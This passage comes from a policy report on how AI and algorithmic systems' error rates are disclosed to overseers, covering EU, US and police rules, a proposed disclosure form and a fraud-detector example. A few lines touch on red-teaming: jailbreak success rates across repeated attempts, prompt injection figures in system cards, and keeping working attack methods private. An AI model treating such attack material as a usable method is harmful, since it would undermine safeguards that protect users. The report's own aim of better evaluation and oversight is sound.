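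The West Midlands committee can only advise, and the commissioner and chief constable make their own decisions. It also depends on the police to tell it what they know. The UK's data protection regulator similarly complained that it had not been told about bias in police face recognition searches, and New York's police resisted publishing gunshot alert outcomes, saying people might misinterpret them. The committee has some influence because it must publish its advice, so the public can see when a chief constable ignores a unanimous vote to reject. Oswald (2023) told the government that such reviews need proper resources, support from senior leaders and a place inside the development process.

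Overseers can also make it easier for developers to report failure by responding well when they do. Developers who expect that response have less reason to lead with their most favourable percentage. At the July 2020 meeting, the force's data laboratory said it was abandoning a model that used reports of community tension to predict violence, because the model could not do so with meaningful accuracy. The committee commended the laboratory for its critical approach.

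The managers who present an AI system's results to a company board often want approval to sell or use it. But companies seldom publish their board papers or detailed minutes, so outsiders can't check which error rates directors saw or what they asked. There is little evidence either that boards routinely accept favourable figures or that they question them well.

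## What laws and regulators require

The West Midlands ethics committee could ask the police for a miss rate, but it had no power to make them measure one. Lawmakers can require a company or agency to do three things: test its system and keep the results, give those results to the regulator, and publish them. Requiring one doesn't guarantee the next. For example, some medical device makers give the FDA full study results but give the public a summary without any rates.

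The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, comes closest to imposing a general duty to publish error rates. Its results so far show that platforms still have considerable discretion even when the law names the metrics.

### Error rates from social media platforms

Platforms use software to find and remove posts that break the law or their own rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report publicly on this moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. The smallest companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the accuracy figures for each official EU language.

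Platforms' early reports varied widely, so the European Commission made a standard template compulsory from July 2025. The template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), requires accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity) for each moderation system. Platforms must justify their indicators and describe how they calculated them. The template has no row for the number of cases tested and doesn't require a confidence interval.

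The regulation asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Among removed posts alone, accuracy is the same as precision and recall is always 100%, since the software flagged every one. To report any other result, a platform has to include posts it left up, and the regulation doesn't specify which ones.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first standard reports from eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025. The three reported rates are enough to estimate what kind of cases each platform counted. For every correct removal there are 1/precision − 1 false alarms and 1/recall − 1 misses, and together these errors make up 1 − accuracy of all cases. So

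correct removals as a share of all cases = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall − 2)

Dividing the result by recall gives the share of cases that really broke the rules, which is the last column here:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
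| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

If each platform's three rates come from one set of cases, the share of violations in those sets runs from about 1% to 96%. Facebook probably counted nearly all posts, while TikTok probably counted mainly posts already under suspicion. Precision and accuracy both depend on the share of violations, so nobody can use this table to rank the platforms.

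YouTube's figures for users' content imply that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules and that the software caught 16 of them, or 0.15%. A program that removed nothing would also be 98.92% accurate. YouTube's moderation is surely better than this. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous six months, says that automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content YouTube acts against. The 0.15% may count only what the software removed without human review. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its software misses 48% of violations.

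Snapchat's three rates can't all come from the same cases. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding, so the 84% accuracy figure must come from different cases or from averaging several systems.

The template did reveal less flattering figures. In August 2025, TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of the year. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. That is the precision in the template, which also shows 91.8% accuracy and 93.8% recall. The fall from 99.2% probably reflects a change of method more than worse moderation. TikTok logged about 154 million fully automated decisions in the second half, so if 2.4% were wrong, it made about 3.7 million errors.

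Most platforms also failed to give a full breakdown by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, which is a fair reason to use countries instead.

### What counts as an error

For most of these decisions, a removal is correct if it follows the platform's own rules, and the platform usually decides whether it does. Google's report for the first half of 2025, the last before the template, shows how many ways one company can measure mistakes:

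| Service | Figure | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 88% correct | A random sample of users' contributions |
| Search, spam detection | About 99% precision | Items the software flagged |
| Play, apps | Under 1% reversed on appeal | Automated enforcement actions |
| Shopping | Under 0.05% overturned | Automated moderation actions |
| Shopping | 71% overturned | Appeals closed in the period |
| YouTube | 0.10–0.15% violating | Video views |

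Google Maps has the best method. People checked a random sample that included content the software had left up, and Google reported a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92% for accuracy. It also reported accuracy with confidence intervals for each language, ranging from 72% for Maltese and 76% for Irish to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. The interval widths suggest that people checked only about 140 contributions per language, but that was enough to reveal a large gap between languages. Google didn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations, so readers can't tell which kind of error Maltese speakers face.

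The two Shopping figures describe the same appeals process. Sellers appealed fewer than seven in every 10,000 decisions and usually won. Reading the 0.05% as an error rate means counting every unappealed decision as correct, as ShotSpotter's maker does with undisputed alerts. Reading the 71% that way overstates errors, because sellers with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube's figure measures how often viewers see violating videos. It would improve if the software removed more videos of every kind, including videos that broke no rules.

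Appeal figures across all platforms also show that platforms make a great many mistakes, but not what share of all their decisions are wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals as an achievement. Maynard, a blogger who analysed the late-2025 reports, calculated that platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they decided, and called this the closest thing to "a self-graded error rate". Outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

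### Who audits the platforms

The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Auditors gave a negative opinion on the basic reporting duty in 22% of cases, down from 31% a year earlier. Some milder criticisms were that reports lacked indicators of accuracy and error, or that published figures didn't match internal data. These audits came before the first standard reports. An auditor can also confirm that a platform published a recall figure without testing whether it is right, which would require checking a sample of posts.

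The European Commission argues that the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation and to check the reports against its public database of individual decisions. Trujillo and colleagues made that check and found that YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content that broke its terms, while the database held about 170,000. The template made such mismatches easier to find. A second round of standard reports followed in August 2026.

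### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats systems used in areas such as policing, hiring, credit and medicine as high-risk. Its accuracy rules mainly require providers to measure accuracy and report it to customers. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state the level and the "relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

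Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The provider must also prepare technical documentation under Annex IV, which authorities can ask to see. It covers the test data, the metrics, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system.

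An overseer with access to that file could answer many of the questions raised by the earlier cases. But the law doesn't specify a metric or require figures for both false positives and false negatives, and it leaves the denominator and margin of error to the provider. A company could declare 99% accuracy for the system in the invented crowd example and apparently satisfy the wording of Article 15, although only one in twelve flags would be right. Recital 74 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) urges providers to communicate performance without "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves.

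Providers of most systems in areas such as hiring and credit assess their own compliance before sale, and market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. The 2024 text also creates a public register that includes the instructions for use, which would make the declared accuracy public. It exempts law enforcement and border control systems from publishing these instructions, so a police force in the EU would learn the accuracy its vendor declares, but local residents might not.

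None of these requirements applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Cobalt, another law firm, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. That is a reasonable ground, since the standards could settle which metrics suit each kind of system. Until the requirements apply, a buyer who wants these figures has to require them in the contract.

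### General-purpose models and SB 53

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 requires a specified error rate. AI companies can voluntarily follow the EU code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose "systemic risk" through, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

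Companies that sign this chapter send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the evaluations and their results, and includes some random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which would let officials check some of the grading themselves. Under the code, they also commit to rigorous tests that others could reproduce. These duties to test and report are substantial, but the duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive information.

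California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one, if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. These developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

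A summary of results does not have to include a number. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but no official has to check the tests before a model is released.

These rules don't cover most of the safety rates in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. Over-refusal, responses about self-harm and ordinary prompt injection are unlikely to count as catastrophic risks, so the companies publish those figures largely by choice and could stop. The voluntary cards contain far more error rates than SB 53 requires.

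### Medical devices in the United States

A US regulation requires a 510(k) summary to discuss the tests behind the company's claim of equivalence and state the conclusions. It doesn't require the summary to report sensitivity, specificity or the number of cases, which helps explain why so many summaries omit them.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed more detailed advice for AI devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft covering a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The draft recommends that labelling explain how the device performed in testing, including in different groups of patients. It includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary that companies could also use in their public documents.

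The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to finish as resources permit. Finishing it wouldn't make the advice compulsory. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies still have a strong reason to follow the advice, because the FDA decides whether they can sell the device.

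The FDA can impose binding conditions, called special controls, on a particular type of device. Under these controls, software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue must have labelling with a detailed summary of its performance tests, including diagnostic accuracy and statistical uncertainty such as confidence intervals. This is the most specific duty described here, and it applies to one narrow kind of product, for which the FDA knew what a correct answer looked like and could choose suitable measures.

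### US federal agencies

The US government has separate rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memo gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using any that didn't comply.

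The memorandum requires an agency to test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. The agency must also write an impact assessment that supports the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis, and have someone who didn't develop the system review the assessment. After deployment, it must keep monitoring the system. These duties involve measurement, but the memorandum doesn't specify an error rate, and an agency that relies on qualitative analysis can describe a benefit without measuring it.

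Agencies must be ready to report to OMB on their compliance. They publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, so the public can learn that a system exists and that an official excused it from a requirement. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish test results, and it doesn't cover national security systems.

### Who should choose the metric

There are good arguments for leaving the choice of metric to the company or agency. The harm from each kind of error depends on the use, so a police force may reasonably concentrate on false alerts and a cancer clinic on misses. Some systems, such as software that corrects for movement in a PET scan, have no sensitivity to report. A metric that suits today's products may not suit the next generation, and changing a law takes years. A compulsory target can also distort the product. For example, if a regulator rewarded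 platforms for recall alone, they could reach 100% by deleting everything.

The organisation that runs the system knows its data best, including which cases have reliable answers and which groups are too small to test. For a small company, a long list of compulsory tests might cost more than the product earns.

These arguments support flexibility about which rate matters most, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the other counts private, because the organisation that chooses the metric usually also benefits from a good result. The DSA's requirement to justify each indicator is a sensible compromise, similar to the one in Texas's agreement with Pieces Technologies.

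The platforms' reports also suggest that prescribing only the names of the metrics solves the smaller part of the problem. All eight platforms reported accuracy, precision and recall, but their figures can't be compared because each company chose its own cases. A regulator could let a platform emphasise precision and still require a random sample of all posts, with people checking both what the software removed and what it left up. Google did something close to this for Maps.

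The table sets out what each rule requires. "Open" means that the rule leaves the choice to the organisation reporting.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Which rate | Denominator | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except the smallest | The public | Accuracy, precision and recall | Open in practice | Yearly paid auditors for the largest platforms; the Commission |
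| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers | Customers; authorities on request; a public register, with exceptions for police and border systems | "Relevant accuracy metrics" | Open | Often the provider before sale; authorities afterwards |
| EU general-purpose code | Companies that sign the safety chapter | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | Evaluation results, no fixed rate | Open | The AI Office |
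| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | The public; a state office for internal use | None, only a summary of risk assessments | None | No routine check; the attorney general can sue |
| FDA 510(k) summary | Device makers | The FDA, then the public | Discussion of tests, no fixed rate | Open | The FDA reviews the submission |
| FDA special controls for scan triage | Makers of that software | The FDA; users, through labelling | Diagnostic accuracy, with uncertainty | Cases in the performance test | The FDA |
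| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | Nobody, because it doesn't bind | Users and the public, if companies follow it | Performance, including by patient group | Open | The FDA, during review |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | OMB; the public sees an inventory and waivers | None fixed | Open | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB |

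## A minimum disclosure for overseers to demand

Most legal rules let the reporting organisation choose the denominator, so an overseer who wants the counts usually has to ask for them. The form below fits on one page, and each line guards against a fault found in the earlier cases.

| What to state | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| The decision the figure supports, and what happens now without the system | A figure that answers a different question. False alarms per face scanned don't tell an officer how far to trust an alert. |
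| The version, threshold and safeguards tested, whether the testers set the threshold beforehand, and any differences in use | Results from another setup. The summary of London's face recognition test gives 89% recognition, but it was 79% at the force's usual threshold. |
| The unit counted | A rate "per 100,000" that could mean summaries, statements or words. |
| True positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, or the reason one is unknown | One kind of error hidden behind another. A violence prediction tool had 74% precision in West Yorkshire and missed 87% of future offenders there. |
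| Excluded, unanswered and inconclusive cases, with reasons | Rates that depend on an unstated choice. Firearm examiners' false positive rate for bullets was 0.7% or 66%, depending on how inconclusive answers counted. |
| How the truth was established, by whom, and whether they knew the system's answer | Silence counted as success, as in ShotSpotter's 97%. |
| Expected prevalence in use, and the resulting precision | Precision from a test with far more true cases than real life. |
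| Results for each relevant group | Averages that fit nobody. A false positive rate of 2.7% in police database searches combined 0.04% for white people with 5.5% for Black people. |
| Attempts allowed | One try mistaken for many. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. |
| Confidence intervals, and the number of independent cases | A perfect score that may come from only a few prompts. |
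| Who ran the test, who paid, and who chose the cases | A vendor's own test presented as independent evidence. |

No field on the form should be left blank, though "unknown" is acceptable if a reason comes with it. If nobody knows the prevalence, the form should give the precision that would result from a low guess at the prevalence and from a high one.

### A benefit-fraud detector

Suppose a council wants software to pick out benefit claims for its fraud investigators. The board paper contains this paragraph:

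> The fraud detector is highly accurate. In a test on 2,000 real claims, 95% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent, and it caught 90% of the fraud. We recommend using it on all 40,000 live claims.

Both percentages are correct. The completed form looks like this:

| Line | Answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose which of 40,000 claims to investigate each year. Investigators now rely on tip-offs. |
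| Version, threshold, safeguards | Version 3.1, flags at a score of 70 out of 100, set before the test. An investigator reviews every flag before any payment stops. Same setup in use. |
| Unit | One claim |
| Four counts | 900 true positives, 50 false positives, 100 false negatives, 950 true negatives |
| Excluded | 100 investigations that ended without a clear answer. The detector flagged 60 of them. |
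| Truth | Council investigators had closed the cases before the test, without seeing a score. |
| Prevalence and precision | 2% (10 of 500 claims in a random review), giving a precision of 27% |
| Groups | Honest claimants wrongly flagged: 22 of 200 disabled people (11%), 28 of 800 others (3.5%) |
| Attempts | One score per claim per year |
| Intervals | Sensitivity 88–92%, false positive rate 3.8–6.5%, prevalence 1.1–3.6%, from 2,000 separate claims |
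| Who | The vendor ran the test, paid for it and chose the cases. |

Half the claims in the test were fraudulent, compared with about 2% of the council's live claims. With the numbers from the form, the paragraph becomes:

> We ask the board to approve a detector that would select which claims we investigate. Of 40,000 claims a year, we expect about 800 to be fraudulent. The detector would flag about 2,680 claims, of which 720 would be fraudulent and 1,960 honest, and it would miss 80 fraudulent ones. It would wrongly flag disabled claimants about three times as often as others. These estimates come from the vendor's own test, which left out 100 unresolved cases. Because we are unsure how common fraud is, the share of correct flags could be from 17% to 40%.

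A board that relied on the first version would expect about 760 flags for the same 720 frauds. If each flag takes an investigator three hours, the board would budget for 2,280 hours of work when the work would actually take 8,040.

The board may still approve the detector after reading the second version. A flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, and the board could hire more investigators or ask for a stricter threshold. It can also use the form to question the vendor about the unresolved cases. If the 60 flagged claims among them were all honest and the other 40 all fraudulent, the expected precision would fall from 27% to 15%. But the honest claims in the test had all looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate, so the detector may do better on ordinary honest claims.

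### A version for general-purpose models

A claim is either fraudulent or not, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. There is no natural prevalence either, because the developer chooses the test prompts. Six lines of the form therefore change:

| Line | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Version, threshold, safeguards | Model, system prompt, classifiers and any fallback model |
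| Four counts | For each subject, the number of harmful prompts and harmful responses, and the number of harmless prompts and refusals. For open-ended tasks, how many responses met a written standard. |
| Truth | The grading rules, who or what applied them, and how often experts disagreed with the grader in each direction |
| Prevalence and precision | Where the prompts came from, how they differ from ordinary use, and the failure rate in a random sample of real use, if anyone has measured it |
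| Groups | Languages, subjects, and short or long conversations |
| Attempts | Success rates after one attempt and after a stated larger number, with the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded |

The advice on graders has official support. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The document mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, but the advice on graders applies to those too.

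The network also advises evaluators to record each change to their prompts or grading rules, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Overseers should ask how many versions the evaluators tried. If a laboratory tries 20 equally good prompts, each with an independent random error of about one percentage point, and reports the best result, that result will on average be almost two points too high.

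### Published templates

The closest published equivalent comes from medicine, where STARD is a checklist for studies of how accurately a test diagnoses a condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a version for AI, developed with more than 240 stakeholders. Its items, like the form's, include the four counts, the treatment of unclear results, confidence intervals and funding. Two of the form's questions come from STARD-AI: whether the people who established the truth knew the system's answer, and whether the testers set the threshold beforehand. STARD-AI also includes whether the condition is as common in the test data as among the intended patients, but not the resulting precision.

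In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus on the circumstances of a test. Their template covers who the auditors were, how the developer chose and paid them, what access they had, and whether anyone reviewed the report. They read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models and found details of auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contracts in only 3, and details of access or resources in 7. No report specified when its results would go out of date. An overseer can add an expiry condition to the version line, such as requiring a new test whenever the vendor updates the software.

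*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for general-purpose models. The card lists the languages tested, the benchmarks, the metrics and how the testers prompted the model. Unlike the one-page form, it comes with a procedure for challenging the developer's claims, including published deadlines for a response. The researchers filled in example cards from developers' disclosures. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages but has no safety results and no outside risk assessment. The card format has no column for the number of questions or a margin of error, so a reader couldn't use it to judge whether a two-point difference between models could be due to chance.

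The similarly named Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, are an online service that automatically gathers published results. Readers can choose a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Missing information appears as a sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." That would suit a board member better than an empty cell. But the service can gather only what has been published, and for the typical benchmark it could fill just 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

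The international network's reporting advice is the most useful source on what to keep private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by ISED, Canada's science and industry department, distinguishes between sharing information with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer. It recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclose their relationship with the developer.

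### Whether templates change reporting

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for decades, with modest results. After the first STARD checklist appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of 1.4 more of its items, according to *STARD 2015*. The journal Radiology made the checklist compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, compared the journal's papers from 2015 and 2019 and found that the median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. Some of that rise may have had other causes.

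All 27 papers from 2019 gave estimates of accuracy with their uncertainty, but despite the journal's rule, few included the information an overseer needs most. Only 3 included the table of four counts, and only 6 explained how they had handled unclear results.

Authors can also complete a checklist wrongly. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 papers on randomised trials. Six came with the wrong version of the checklist, and five of the other six papers did not fully match what their authors had ticked. The sample is tiny, but the researchers' worry that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors applies to boards too.

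Three teams have run randomised trials of ways to improve reporting. Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed reviewers a list of items to check (*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, 2023). Struthers, Harwood and colleagues gave authors a template to write in (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, 2025). Blanco, Schroter and colleagues had a trained researcher check each paper and send the authors specific requests (*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, 2020).

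| Trial | Method | Papers | Items reported, with the method | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speich and colleagues, trial results | Reminder to reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial plans | Reminder to reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues | Writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% |
| Blanco and colleagues | Trained checker | 24 | 88% | 71% |

Only the trained checker made a statistically significant difference. That trial was small, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six papers the journal rejected. The template trial is inconclusive because most of the 130 authors who joined never submitted a manuscript. The pattern still makes sense, because a person who returns a paper with a list of gaps is harder to ignore than a form. An overseer should appoint somebody to compare the completed form with the test records and return it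 if anything is missing. All these studies concern medical journals, so the effect on police forces or AI laboratories is unknown.

### Objections and replies

Thorough reporting is a serious burden for small organisations. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it takes time that auditors may not have, and Reuel and colleagues note that organisations have historically been slow to adopt forms they must fill in by hand. ONC, the US health department's office for health IT, made a similar argument in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. As part of a package to reduce burdens on developers, it proposed dropping its requirement for AI "model cards", which describe a tool's purpose, risks and training data. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office cited a "lack of demonstrated clinical utility". The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition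 label in a letter about the proposal. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed and revised requirements to reduce compliance costs.

A description of a tool may be of little use to a doctor who needs its error rate. Most of the form takes little work to fill in, because anyone who has run a proper test already has the counts. Establishing the truth about each case takes the most work. At three hours per claim, the council's random review of 500 claims would take 1,500 hours, while the detector's false alarms would take 5,880 hours every year. Small councils could share a test or make the vendor supply one. The objection remains strong for low-risk tools, such as software that sorts a council's post, and a few lines would be enough for those.

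The form requires counts, not source code or training data, so vendors would have a weak case if they argued that it exposes commercial secrets. Unflattering results are not a trade secret, and a competitor could do little with the knowledge that a product wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 honest claims. A vendor may have a good reason to protect the test cases or the details of how scores are calculated, and can show those to the overseer in confidence.

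The risk of helping attackers justifies more secrecy. A fraudster gains little from knowing that the detector misses one fraud in ten, but could exploit the knowledge that it misses most frauds involving undeclared rent. Published jailbreaks are worse, because anyone can copy them. ISED therefore recommends sharing attack methods only with trusted bodies and developers. It also advises keeping some test questions private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. These are good reasons to withhold methods and specific weaknesses from the public, but not to withhold the overall miss rate or to keep information from the overseer.

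Eleven lines may also be too many for lay members with 17 minutes per project, as the West Midlands committee had. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level. Members could start with a short paragraph of counts, like the rewritten one, and turn to the form for details. Somebody still has to check the form before the meeting, and without that help the objection holds. At the 87 minutes per paper that the trained checker needed, eight projects would take nearly 12 hours.

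Vendors can also game any required metric, and ISED warns that overly rigid reporting may encourage this. If the board demanded higher precision, the vendor could raise the fraud detector's threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.5%, precision would rise from 27% to 67%, but the number of missed frauds would rise from 80 to 400. The vendor can't hide those extra missed frauds when the form requires all four counts. The form alone won't stop it from choosing easy test cases or defining errors in its own favor, but overseers can make this harder by choosing the cases themselves, or having someone independent do so, and by fixing the definitions before the test.

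Some errors are almost impossible to observe. The detector would leave about 37,320 claims unflagged, with perhaps 80 frauds among them. A random check of 500 of those claims would find about one fraud. By the exact method, that result is compatible with anything from 2 to about 415 missed frauds among all the unflagged claims, and investigators might not recognise a clever fraud even when they check it. A test with planted cases can help, but it covers only the kinds of fraud the testers thought of. Although the form can't solve this problem, it can prevent an unknown number of misses from appearing as zero in a board paper. The overseer can then decide whether to approve the system knowing that its misses can't be counted.

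### What to publish and what to keep for the overseer

| Public | Overseer only |
|---|---|
| The decision, the version, the unit and a description of the safeguards | The exact threshold, if knowing it would help people evade the system |
| The four counts, exclusions and confidence intervals | Individual case records |
| Expected prevalence and precision | Test questions that will be used again |
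| False alarms by group | Misses by type of fraud or attack, and counts so small that they could identify someone |
| How the truth was established | Working attack methods |
| Who ran the test, who paid and who chose the cases | Contract terms that are commercially sensitive |

When an organisation withholds something, the public version should say what was withheld and why. For the fraud detector, one sentence would do: "We are not publishing the results for each type of fraud because they would show people which frauds the system misses, but the council's auditor has seen them." Claimants would then know that the figures exist and whom to ask about them.
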